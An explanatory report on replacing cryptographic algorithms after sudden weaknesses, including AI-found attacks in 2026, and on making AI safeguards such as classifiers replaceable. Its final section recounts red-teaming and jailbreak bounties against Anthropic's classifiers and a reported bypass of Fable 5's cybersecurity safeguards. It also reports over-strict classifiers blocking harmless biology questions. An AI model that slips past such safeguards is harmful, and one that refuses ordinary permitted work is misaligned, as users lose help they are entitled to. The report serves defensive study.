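An evaluation can end with a candidate's withdrawal, as it did for the lattice signature scheme HAWK. In May 2026, NIST advanced HAWK and eight other candidates to the third round of a search for additional signatures. To recover a HAWK private key, an attacker has to find a hidden transformation between two lattices. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had shown that an extra symmetry in the lattice would reduce this to a search in about half as many dimensions, but they didn't know of a symmetry that worked, according to The Hacker News (2026). Claude Mythos Preview found one. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced the attack in July, and *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme. No product depended on HAWK, so the withdrawal harmed nobody. The other eight candidates don't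 use lattices, so losing HAWK did little to reduce the variety of spares.

The main alternatives to ML-KEM and ML-DSA in December 2026 were:

| Algorithm | Used for | Mathematical basis | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| HQC | Establishing keys | Error-correcting codes | NIST picked it in March 2025 and planned to finish the standard in 2027 |
| Classic McEliece | Establishing keys | Error-correcting codes | No NIST standard; the international body ISO has been working on one |
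| FrodoKEM | Establishing keys | Unstructured lattices | No NIST standard; ISO has been working on one |
| SLH-DSA | Signatures | Hash functions | NIST standard since August 2024 |
| LMS and XMSS | Signatures | Hash functions | NIST-approved since 2020, for signers who can keep an exact count |
| FN-DSA | Signatures | Structured lattices | NIST picked it in 2022 but hasn't finished the standard |
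| Eight remaining candidates | Signatures | Various, none of them lattices | Third round of NIST's evaluation |

HQC and Classic McEliece are based on error-correcting codes, which were invented to repair messages that arrive damaged. The sender deliberately adds errors, and only someone with the private key can remove them efficiently. Classic McEliece goes back to 1978 and has held up well against attacks, but its public key takes up about 524,000 bytes at the strength of ML-KEM-768. HQC's public key takes up about 4,500 bytes, and its replies about 9,000.

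Signatures have the better backup in SLH-DSA, a finished standard that relies only on hash functions. Unlike LMS and XMSS, it doesn't require the signer to keep track of which one-time keys have been used. Its smallest signatures are 7,856 bytes, more than three times the size of ML-DSA-44's, and they are slow to produce. That is probably acceptable for a company that signs a firmware update once a month, but a busy web server would struggle.

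The position is worse for key establishment. If someone had broken structured lattices in December 2026, an organisation limited to finished NIST standards would have had no other post-quantum algorithm to switch to. Even after NIST finishes the HQC standard, software makers will have to add HQC to their products and test it before organisations can use it as a backup.

A spare should also fail for different reasons than the algorithm it replaces. FN-DSA is a poor backup for ML-DSA by this measure, because both rely on structured lattices. FrodoKEM, which uses unstructured lattices, is a better backup for ML-KEM, but a broader attack on lattices could still break both. *Beyond LWE* (2026) finds that, under its assumptions, quantum computers could quickly find approximate solutions to several of the main problems about unstructured lattices too if someone solved the dihedral coset problem,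 a question about hidden symmetries that mathematicians linked to lattices more than twenty years ago. FrodoKEM protects against attacks on the structure, while HQC, which doesn't use lattices, would also protect against a wider failure of lattices.

### The dispute over hybrids

Until December 2026, the NSA preferred not to use hybrids. Its guidance for national security systems allows only ML-KEM and ML-DSA for general use, and it saw no security need to add a second algorithm. It objected mainly to the complexity of hybrids, because engineers have to build, test and certify two algorithms and the code that combines them. They also have to migrate again when they want to remove the traditional half. A hybrid doesn't protect against every failure either, since a programming error in one half that reveals the computer's memory can expose both secrets.

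Germany's and France's security agencies took the opposite view and recommended hybrids for the transition, because experts had studied the new algorithms for a much shorter time and might still find a serious weakness, as they did in SIKE. New code is also a risk, even if the mathematics is sound. In late 2023 researchers found that several implementations of Kyber, the draft version of ML-KEM, took slightly different amounts of time depending on secret data, which could let an attacker work out the private key. An attacker who recovered the Kyber key in a hybrid with X25519 would still have had to break X25519.

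Suppose each half has a 5% chance of failing against ordinary computers within ten years. If the risks were independent, the chance of both failing would be 0.25%, which is a large reduction in risk for 64 bytes. The true figure is probably higher, because AI labs are using the same models to search for weaknesses in both, and a model that can break one may be able to break the other.

In its December 2026 advisory, the NSA accepted hybrid key exchange for organisations that need it, if they follow the standard by Kwiatkowski and colleagues. Valsorda calls this a reversal of all the NSA's previous recommendations and attributes it to haste, since X25519MLKEM768 is the most widely available post-quantum option. Valsorda thinks the change makes it more plausible that the agency disliked hybrids just because it wanted to keep things simple, rather than for the worse motives some critics had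 suspected.

Valsorda may be reading a little too much into one sentence. One of the three hybrids the standard defines pairs ML-KEM-1024 with the larger elliptic curve P-384. The NSA has approved both before, so it could accept that hybrid without lowering its requirements.

For key exchange, the supporters of hybrids have the better argument. Browsers already contain X25519, so the extra code is mostly old and well tested. The complexity argument against hybrids is stronger for certificates, where a hybrid needs new key formats and new trust anchors, and where a later break doesn't expose previously recorded traffic.

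### If X25519 weakens

Supporters of hybrids mostly assumed that the new half would fail first. In December 2026 the older half came into question after the NSA announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography in use. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic and OpenAI, these weaknesses are separate from those in the lattice papers. Valsorda infers from the NSA's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves, including X25519, are broken or much weaker than people thought, though neither the agency nor the companies have confirmed this.

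An attacker who records a connection can later read it in these cases:

| What the attacker can break | X25519 alone | ML-KEM alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| X25519 | Readable | Safe | Safe |
| ML-KEM | Safe | Readable | Safe |
| Both | Readable | Readable | Readable |

If X25519 fails, the hybrid is as strong as ML-KEM alone. People who adopted the hybrid to guard against a flaw in ML-KEM would lose that safeguard, but ML-KEM would still protect their traffic, while traffic under X25519 alone would be readable. This would be true even if the attack on X25519 ran on ordinary computers, years before anyone expected to need ML-KEM.

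Removing the weak half would not be urgent, because it adds almost no overhead and might still slow down some attackers, but nobody should rely on it. The quickest way to restore the backup protection would be to switch to the hybrid with P-384, which the standard already includes. P-384 would still fall to a large quantum computer, and it might fall sooner if the attack on smaller curves improves.

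Combining ML-KEM with HQC would be a more lasting choice, because a quantum computer couldn't break either half with any known practical attack. HQC would add about 13,500 bytes to each exchange instead of 64. The browser's two public keys would need at least four packets, so browser makers would first have to find out which firewalls and servers can handle them.

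## How fast can algorithms be replaced when a weakness is found without warning?

In 2017 Estonia learned that hundreds of thousands of its identity cards had weak keys, and began replacing the keys about eight weeks later. It could move this fast because the chips already supported a second algorithm and people could update their cards over the internet. In December 2026 the US government also urged operators to hurry, but didn't tell them which algorithms were weak.

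### Estonia's identity cards

Estonians use their identity cards to log in to banks and government websites, sign contracts and vote online. The chip in each card holds the owner's private keys. On cards issued since October 2014, the chip generated these as 2,048-bit RSA keys, using a library from the German manufacturer Infineon.

An RSA key needs two large secret primes. A chip can find one by testing random numbers, but this is slow, so Infineon's library tried only numbers of this form:

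p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

Here M is the product of the first 126 primes, and k and a are random. No number of this form is divisible by any of those small primes, so the chip finds a prime sooner. But M is fixed and about 971 bits long, while p has only 1,024 bits, so there are far fewer possible primes than there should be. Researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and their colleagues found a way to use this to factor the public key. They estimated that factoring one key would take at most about 140 years on a single processor core. An attacker could rent thousands of cores and finish within weeks, for roughly $20,000 to $40,000.

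The fault was in the shortcut the library used to choose primes, not in RSA itself. The shortcut also left a pattern in every public key the library generated, so officials could tell exactly which cards were affected.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2017 | The researchers report the flaw privately to Infineon |
| 30 August | They tell the Estonian authorities |
| 5 September | Estonia announces that about 750,000 cards are affected |
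| 16 October | The researchers announce the flaw and release a test for weak keys, but not the method of attack |
| Late October | Estonia starts updating cards, and the researchers publish the method |
| 3 November | Estonia suspends the certificates of about 760,000 cards that still have old keys |
| 31 March 2018 | Updates end |

In September, Estonia closed the public directory of the cards' keys, since an attacker needs the public key to start. It left the cards active because suspending them would have cut people off from services they used every day. Local elections went ahead in October with online voting. The government suspended the certificates only after the attack method became public and the risk of an attack grew.

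The chips could already use elliptic curves, so the card makers didn't have to produce three-quarters of a million new cards. An owner put the card in a reader at home, the chip created a new key on the curve P-384, and the authorities issued a certificate for it. People could also update their cards at police offices. The update service couldn't cope with the demand at first, so for a few days the authorities gave priority to about 35,000 people who needed their cards most, such as doctors and officials. By the end of March 2018, people had updated nearly 500,000 cards, roughly 350,000 of them remotely. Many of the remaining owners had never used their card online.

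The longest delay was the almost seven months that Infineon had the report before the researchers told the Estonian authorities. Estonia then needed about two months to prepare the update, so the update might have been ready in April if someone had told Estonia in February.

### The announcements of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models and had promptly reported them to the US government.

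The public learned of this on 2 December from a joint statement by NSA, CISA, and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president. They announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. After consulting the companies, the agencies concluded that recent AI advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography.

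On the same day, the NSA published a more urgent advisory for the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the advisory tells them to inventory their public-key algorithms, modernise their certificate systems, decide what to do about equipment that cannot be updated, and move to TLS 1.3.

Late that evening, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle issued a statement supporting the government's guidance, according to ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, confirmed that the company had received a briefing and called the matter "a big deal", but couldn't give details.

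NIST (2026) followed on 3 December, saying that it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It also told organisations to accelerate their migration, starting with high-risk and critical systems. Soghoian (2026), an independent cybersecurity expert, writes in the essay *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST is reviewing its standards for the older public-key algorithms and plans to bring forward their retirement dates.

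Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists on 3 December that the warning wasn't about Anthropic's lattice papers, although many people had assumed it was. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes him as saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". The NCSC had heard about it from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether an attack needs a quantum computer.

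In their statement two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They added that the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Estonia's problem was a faulty library, which a manufacturer can correct, but a weakness in the mathematics affects every implementation of the algorithm, including correct ones.

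On 6 December Reuters reported that the NSA was considering rules for AI research on cryptography. The proposals include security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive work, and giving the NSA a first look at any significant findings, according to the Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the agency's request. Reuters couldn't find out whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

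### What the NSA's list of algorithms might mean

As of 7 December, neither the government nor the two AI companies had named an algorithm, so outsiders were studying the wording of the advisory. Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptographic library, thinks 256-bit elliptic curves are broken or much weaker than people believed. These include P-256 and Curve25519, which together protect most traditional key exchanges on the web.

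The main evidence is a list of algorithms that the NSA wants operators to look for. It includes all elliptic curves "other than P-384 or P-521", the signature family that contains Ed25519, and pairing-based cryptography, which mostly uses groups of about 256 bits. RSA isn't on the list. Valsorda also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers. The NSA called the discoveries a significant threat, but a new quantum attack would be one only if quantum computers had advanced a lot, and the agency didn't mention such an advance.

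Hurst, who has worked on certificate systems for years, found the same list inconclusive. The NSA's earlier guidance specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so Hurst would expect the same list with or without a new attack. Matishak and Martin likewise point out that the NSA didn't describe the listed algorithms as broken, and that none of them is approved for national security systems.

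Hurst's objection considerably weakens the argument from the list, because the list isn't evidence for either explanation if the NSA would have written the same one either way. A footnote in the advisory gives Valsorda slightly better support. It allows 2,048-bit RSA where old systems need it, but the NSA made no such exception for P-256, which is stronger by the usual estimates (128 bits versus 112). But there may be an ordinary explanation, such as a large amount of old government equipment that supports only RSA.

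Other hints came from people who may know more. Soghoian reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256 was broken in the cryptographers' sense, which may mean only that an attack is faster than it should be. Prince advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thinks people are reading too much into the advisories and calls the migration a strategic priority, not an emergency.

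| Question | Stated by the agencies or the labs | Inferred or reported by others |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the weakness? | In the mathematics of some cryptography in use | In public-key algorithms, because post-quantum standards replace only those |
| Which algorithm is weak? | Not stated | 256-bit elliptic curves, according to Valsorda; P-256, according to Schneier's source |
| Does an attack need a quantum computer? | Not stated | Probably not, according to Valsorda |
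| How practical is an attack? | No immediate and widespread threat | A few rich organisations might manage it, according to Valsorda |
| Are ML-KEM and ML-DSA affected? | No | Nobody has suggested that they are |

Valsorda's guess is probably the best available, and Schneier's source makes it more likely. But it is still a guess, and an operator who treats it as fact could replace a sound algorithm with a weak one.

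### Migrating without knowing what is weak

The delivery company from the earlier example has three systems to worry about. Its benefits files and its 4,000 handheld scanners use RSA. Customers' connections to its website use X25519, unless the browser and the server both support the hybrid.

| If the weakness is in | Website connections | Benefits files | Handheld scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit elliptic curves | Urgent | Can follow the existing plan | Can follow the existing plan |
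| RSA | Can follow the existing plan | Urgent | Urgent |
| Both | Urgent | Urgent | Urgent |

The company should turn on the hybrid immediately, because that costs almost nothing and it would have to do so anyway. It should also ask the insurer to speed up its program. Deciding whether to replace the scanners now is difficult, because replacing them all would cost $2 million if each one costs $500, and it might be unnecessary. But if RSA is the problem, waiting would leave customers' addresses exposed for years.

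Mosca's inequality doesn't settle this because nobody outside the briefings knows z, the time until an attack. The company planned for nine years when it was thinking about quantum computers, but z could be a few months if the attack runs on ordinary computers. It could also be zero for an intelligence agency and ten years for a criminal, so the company has to consider who would want its data. Whitehouse doesn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which is reassuring for a delivery company but not for a defence ministry.

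### The arguments for and against secrecy

When researchers find a bug in a browser, they usually tell its maker and wait for an update, often about 90 days, before publishing. If they disclosed a way to break RSA or elliptic curves on that schedule, attackers would have the method long before most operators were ready, because replacements exist but will take years to install everywhere. Attackers could also use the method to decrypt traffic they have already recorded.

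Even a hint can be enough for others to find an attack. In October 2017, the researchers who found the flaw in Infineon's library released a test for weak keys but withheld their method for about two weeks. The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange worked out an attack from that limited disclosure before the paper appeared. An attacker in 2026 could give the same kind of hint to an AI model. The labs therefore have good reason to withhold both their methods and the dates of the discoveries, since the dates might help someone judge which models could repeat them.

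Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings and are strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models, so that the models don't help people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when, because encryption is a "huge national security issue".

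Soghoian objects that the lack of solid information is causing panic. People may rush through a change as large as the Y2K repairs, which fixed software that couldn't handle the year 2000, without the years of planning and testing that companies had then. A hurried migration costs more and can take important systems offline. Secrecy also means that operators who were briefed, such as Cloudflare, can plan for the real weakness, while others, such as hospitals, have to guess from what they read on blogs.

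Another objection is to the NSA's role in the decision, because the agency breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones and may gain from a weakness that others don't know about. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of these weaknesses, and argues that the government's procedure for deciding when to disclose vulnerabilities favours secrecy. He wants NIST to speak for the government, and cryptographers to be briefed and free to discuss what they are told. No evidence has emerged that the NSA knew, but its two roles make its reassurances harder to accept.

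The case for naming the algorithm is stronger than the case for publishing the method. Six days after learning of the flaw, Estonia told the public which cards were affected, so people could prepare. The labs' rivals and foreign intelligence agencies have presumably read Valsorda's post, so they would learn little from confirmation that P-256 is weak, but the delivery company would learn that its scanners can wait. If the weak algorithm is one nobody has guessed, naming it would give away more, but it would also be more useful to operators who are now working on the wrong system. Saying roughly how much an attack would cost would help operators too, though it could show rivals how close they are to mounting one.

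The arguments for pausing research are weaker. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans couldn't, since "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that testing gives defenders time to act by finding weaknesses early. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

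A pause might still make sense if the labs' security were poor, because a thief can't steal a result that nobody has produced. But defenders then wouldn't know whether the same idea works against the algorithms they are about to adopt as stopgaps, which is the most useful question to answer after the first discovery.

### What can change in days, months and years

| Time needed | What can change | What limits the speed |
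|---|---|---|
| Days to weeks | Key exchange on up-to-date servers, and the keys in individual website certificates | Testing, and old equipment in between |
| Months | An organisation's private certificates | Every device and program that checks them |
| Years | Public roots, and algorithms fixed in hardware | Other people's devices, and the life of the equipment |

Key exchange comes first because recorded traffic is at risk and the software is ready. A web server operator with a recent version of OpenSSL can turn on X25519MLKEM768 by updating the software or changing its settings. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic, and that people whose devices update automatically will get it without doing anything.

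A website can also replace its own certificate quickly. An attacker who could calculate the private key for a site's P-256 certificate could impersonate the site. The site's operator can get an RSA certificate from an automated certificate authority within minutes and install it on the server. But the attacker could keep using the old certificate until it expired, unless browsers learned that the authority had revoked it. Certificates issued in late 2026 can be valid for up to 200 days. Visitors would also remain exposed to certificates forged under an old root.

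Companies often run a private certification authority for their laptops, servers and internal programs. They control both ends of these connections, so they don't have to wait for browser makers. Valsorda advises moving these systems to ML-DSA. A company has to install the new root on every device, issue new certificates, and then remove the old root. The last step could take months if some printers or door locks don't support ML-DSA.

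Public roots take years to replace because they depend on other people's devices. If a piece of hardware's algorithm can't be changed, the main decision is what to buy. From 1 January 2027, new equipment for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. The NSA warned that buying anything else could lead to costly replacements. It also warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*.

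Hurst suggests that buyers ask suppliers to demonstrate how they would change the algorithm a device uses to check its firmware. If the supplier would have to replace the circuit board, the buyer can still choose another product. A public advisory also helps engineers explain to the purchasing department why this requirement belongs in the contract.

### RSA and P-384 as stopgaps

An organisation that can't use ML-DSA yet may still be able to stop using 256-bit curves. The NSA told operators to use 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 for new roots, with 2,048-bit RSA as an exception for old systems. Valsorda recommends the same order of preference. Most existing software can already check RSA and P-384 signatures because both are traditional algorithms.

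P-384 helps only if the new attack becomes much harder on larger curves. For a curve of n bits, the best general attack known publicly takes about 2^(n/2) steps. Nobody outside the briefings knows how fast the new attack is, or whether it concerns curves at all, but some invented figures show what a larger curve could achieve:

| Steps needed by the attack | P-256 | P-384 |
|---|---|---|
| 2^(n/2), the best publicly known | 2^128 | 2^192 |
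| 2^(n/3), invented | 2^85 | 2^128 |
| 2^(n/4), invented | 2^64 | 2^96 |
| 2^(n/8), invented | 2^32 | 2^48 |

An attack in the second row would leave P-384 as strong as P-256 was supposed to be. With an attack in the third row, a large organisation could break P-256, but breaking P-384 would take about four billion times as much work. An attack in the last row would make both useless. An improved attack could move P-384 down a row at any time, and nobody could withdraw the signatures or traffic that relied on it.

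RSA rests on factoring, a different problem from the one behind elliptic curves, so it is a better fallback if only curves are weak. The NSA knows about the discoveries and still allows RSA, which is moderately good evidence that RSA is not badly affected. Prince advises assuming that it is, which is a reason for caution. Valsorda also recommends preparing for the possibility that attacks on elliptic curves, RSA or both improve within weeks or months.

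Neither stopgap resists a large quantum computer. An organisation that moves its roots to P-384 in 2027 will have to move them again a few years later, so it makes sense to go directly to ML-DSA wherever devices support it. Where they don't, moving to P-384 first still gives staff practice and shows them which devices they can't update.

### The labs' deadline and the UK's advice

Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now. They now aim for the first half of 2027 and intend to finish their critical systems sooner. That gives them less than seven months from their statement.

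The NCSC responded to the NSA's advisory by urging organisations to take urgent action, but it kept its existing timetable. Under its *PQC migration roadmap unveiled*, organisations should find the systems that need upgrades and make a plan by 2028, carry out the most important upgrades from 2028 to 2031, and finish everything by 2035. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, wants those with sensitive data, critical systems or complicated dependencies to move faster, but recommends "a measured approach" for most others. These organisations can start with the NCSC's recommended TLS settings and ask their cloud providers about their plans.

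Whitehouse added that the deadlines "aren't optional". Some organisations had treated them as optional because they doubted that anyone would ever build a large quantum computer. If an AI model can find an attack that runs on ordinary computers, that doubt is no longer a good reason to wait. In a blog post on cryptographic agility, the NCSC also warns that cryptography is developing faster than people are used to and that their approach "needs to keep pace".

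The labs want to finish in months, while the NCSC, which also knows about the discovery, is content with years. The labs know their own results in full and may see more danger in them. They are also attractive targets for foreign governments, and their systems are new and run mostly on software that they or their cloud providers can update. The NCSC has to advise hospitals, water companies and small businesses, many of which would disrupt their own systems if they tried to finish by June. The NSA's tone is more urgent than the NCSC's partly because it was addressing the operators of classified networks, whose information may have to stay secret for decades.

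For most organisations, the NCSC's advice is sensible as long as they don't treat 2028 as the date to start. They can turn on hybrid key exchange and begin an inventory now, without knowing which algorithm will turn out to be weak. The timetable is riskier for systems that depend entirely on 256-bit curves for signatures, such as devices that use them to check software updates. If Valsorda is right and the attack comes to require fewer resources, the devices' manufacturers may not have until 2031 to replace the algorithm.

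## What would make the safeguards of an AI system replaceable?

The safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening will probably need to be replaced eventually, for much the same reasons as algorithms. A safeguard is any measure that keeps an AI system from causing harm, such as a filter on its inputs and outputs. Someone may find a way past a safeguard without warning, or a more capable model may need a stronger one. A developer may also want to replace a safeguard that is so strict it blocks harmless requests. The work of replacing a safeguard depends mostly on how separable it is, meaning how much of the system the developer can leave unchanged.

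### From trained refusals to limits on access

Suppose a company offers a chemistry tutor built on an AI model. The tutor should explain titration to a sixteen-year-old but not help anyone make a chemical weapon. The company could use any or all of these safeguards, which run from the least separable to the most:

| Safeguard | How it works | What to rebuild if it fails | What to test again |
|---|---|---|---|
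| Trained refusals | The developer trains the model itself to decline certain requests | The model, through further training | Everything the model does |
| Separate classifier | A smaller AI system scores requests and answers, and software stops those that score too high | The classifier | What it catches, what it wrongly stops, and how fast it runs |
| Written policy | A general classifier reads the company's rules each time it checks a message | The text of the rules | How the classifier applies the new wording |
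| Limits on access | Only approved people can use the model, or some of its abilities | The approval procedure | Who gets in, including people already approved |

Trained refusals are hard to replace because they are stored in the same billions of numbers, called weights, as the model's grammar and its knowledge of chemistry. Nobody can cut out the refusals and insert a new version, so the developer has to train the model further, which can change answers unrelated to weapons. This is like replacing RSA in a program that has it hard-coded in fifty places, without a list of those places.

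The other safeguards in the table don't change the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to all users, while organisations that want Mythos have to apply through a verification programme. If all the safeguards were part of the weights, Anthropic would probably have to train and test two models.

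For Fable 5, an earlier version, Anthropic combined classifiers, access limits, trained refusals and later review of how people had used the model. Having several layers makes a failed safeguard easier to replace, because the others still give some protection while the developer rebuilds it.

### How a list of rules becomes a classifier

Classifiers are fairly easy to rebuild with a method that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, developed at Anthropic. It starts from a constitution, which here means a list in ordinary language of what the classifier should allow and what it should block. The team turns the list into a classifier in four steps:

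1. Staff write the constitution. The one for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals.
2. A language model writes requests and answers for each category, so every example comes with a label.
3. Software varies the examples by translating and rewording them, and a model adds others that imitate known attempts to get past safeguards.
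4. The team trains a classifier on the labelled examples, together with a pool of harmless ones that keeps down wrongful refusals.

Staff change what the classifier blocks by editing the list and repeating the other steps. Without the permitted half of the list, the classifier refuses too much.

The 2025 system had one classifier for requests and another for answers. The answer classifier updated its score after every token, which is a word or part of a word, so it could stop a harmful answer partway through.

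To test a first version, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer nearly all questions in a forbidden area. They offered up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One reported jailbreak seemed to work, but the fault was in the software connecting the classifier to the model. A team that replaces a classifier therefore has to test the connection too.

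That first version refused far more harmless requests than later ones. The team then wrote a new constitution for chemical weapons and trained new classifiers from a smaller model. In automated tests, the protected system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that the team had kept out of the training data, compared with 14% for the model alone. It needed 23.7% more computing and refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests.

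### Constitutional Classifiers++

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) kept the method but replaced the design. Its "exchange classifier" reads each answer together with the request that led to it, because some answers look harmless on their own. This caught more harmful answers but used more compute, so they put a check that needs less compute in front of it.

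The final design first checks all traffic with a probe, a very small calculation on numbers that the guarded model already produces as it writes. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores for that traffic.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious flaws found by testers | Refusals per ten million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
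| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 7,300 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 queries | 3,800 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 queries | 3,600 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 queries | 5,000 |

The final design's refusal rate was 0.05%, or 5,000 per ten million requests. That figure includes justified refusals, so at most 5,000 were wrongful.

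The final design clearly saves computing, but it is not clearly more secure than the third. Testers found one serious flaw in 198,000 queries to the final design, and at the third design's rate they would have found one or two. Paid testing can also miss flaws. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third design, but experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort.

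The training examples remained useful when the classifier changed. Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on about a quarter of the examples they had used for the third design, even though a probe works quite differently from a language model. Like the purpose in the contract-signing program, the constitution fixes what the safeguard is for and lets the developer change how it works.

The probe is less separable because it uses a particular model's internal numbers, so a developer who replaces the model also has to train a new probe. The developer can keep a classifier that reads only text, but should still test it with the new model. Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers guarding different Claude models because the 2025 study had shown that security depended mainly on the classifier.

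The probe and the larger classifier also make somewhat different mistakes, so they work better together than alone. But their combined score can fail even when one of them works, unlike a hybrid of two cryptographic algorithms.

### Two replacements for Fable 5

Anthropic twice replaced classifiers on a product in public use in the summer of 2026. It had released the product, Fable 5, on 9 June with deliberately broad classifiers. When one of them flags a request, a less capable model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) put the average fallback rate at under 5% of sessions. This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% above, because one session can contain many requests and Fable 5's classifiers covered more subjects.

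On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on the model, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users got the model back the next day. However, the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

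The second replacement made a classifier less strict. Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology questions blocked, including everyday ones about symptoms and lab results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the constitution to set out harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data, and retrained and checked the classifier. The work took several weeks and reduced the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%.

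Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but it gave no figure for how many get through, so outsiders can judge the gain in convenience better than the effect on safety.

Neither account mentions any retraining of Fable 5 itself. Anthropic changed the classifiers in weeks because it could leave the model alone.

### Rules that the classifier reads each time

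A few weeks is still a long time if people are already exploiting a flaw. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two classifiers that don't need retraining when the rules change. A developer supplies a written policy, and the classifier reasons about whether each message breaks it. The chemistry tutor's owner could write a new rule in the morning and apply it that afternoon. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, the change takes hours instead of weeks.

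This speed reduces accuracy somewhat. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 79.3% on ToxicChat, a public test of harmful messages to chatbots, compared with 81.3% for the tool OpenAI uses internally. These F1 scores combine the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful messages found. According to Maginative, the same model was right only 46.3% of the time on a harder test with several policies at once, but this was better than GPT-5, a much larger model, which scored 43.2%.

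OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than a model that reasons about every message, and that this reasoning takes time and computing. Maginative reports that such safety reasoning took up to 16% of OpenAI's total computing in some launches. These figures date from October 2025, and newer models may well apply policies more accurately.

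A developer could use both methods in turn. It could enforce a new rule the same day with a classifier that reads the policy, accept slower answers and more mistakes for a few weeks, and then switch to a trained classifier. The same written rules could serve as the policy for the first and the constitution for the second. Even the same-day version needs testing, because a small change in the policy's wording can affect messages that nobody had in mind.

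### What a developer needs to have ready

Anthropic made its replacements fairly quickly, but had to improvise the first one under a government order. The cryptographic cases suggest six preparations that would make such changes more routine, though these are not an established standard for AI.

| Requirement | Counterpart in cryptography | Public evidence of use in AI |
|---|---|---|
| A stable interface between the model and the safeguard | Software libraries that a program can call without naming an algorithm | Partial: Anthropic changed Fable 5's classifier and kept the fallback procedure |
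| A version identifier in the logs | Algorithm identifiers | No clear example |
| A record of which products rely on which safeguard | Cryptographic inventory | Partial: Anthropic's help pages list classifiers by subject |
| A tested standby | A spare algorithm, such as HQC | Partial: a less capable model answers flagged requests |
| A trial beside the old safeguard | Chrome's trial of Kyber with 10% of users | Yes: Cunningham and colleagues ran one for a month |
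| A rule for removal | NIST's end date for Triple DES | No clear example |

The version identifier matters to outsiders as well as to the developer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing firm Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, a weaker model answered roughly 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions. After the August change, the same tasks might produce a different score even though the underlying model was the same. A tester who knew the classifier's version could tell where the difference came from. After a failure, the developer needs the version identifier to find the answers that a faulty version let through.

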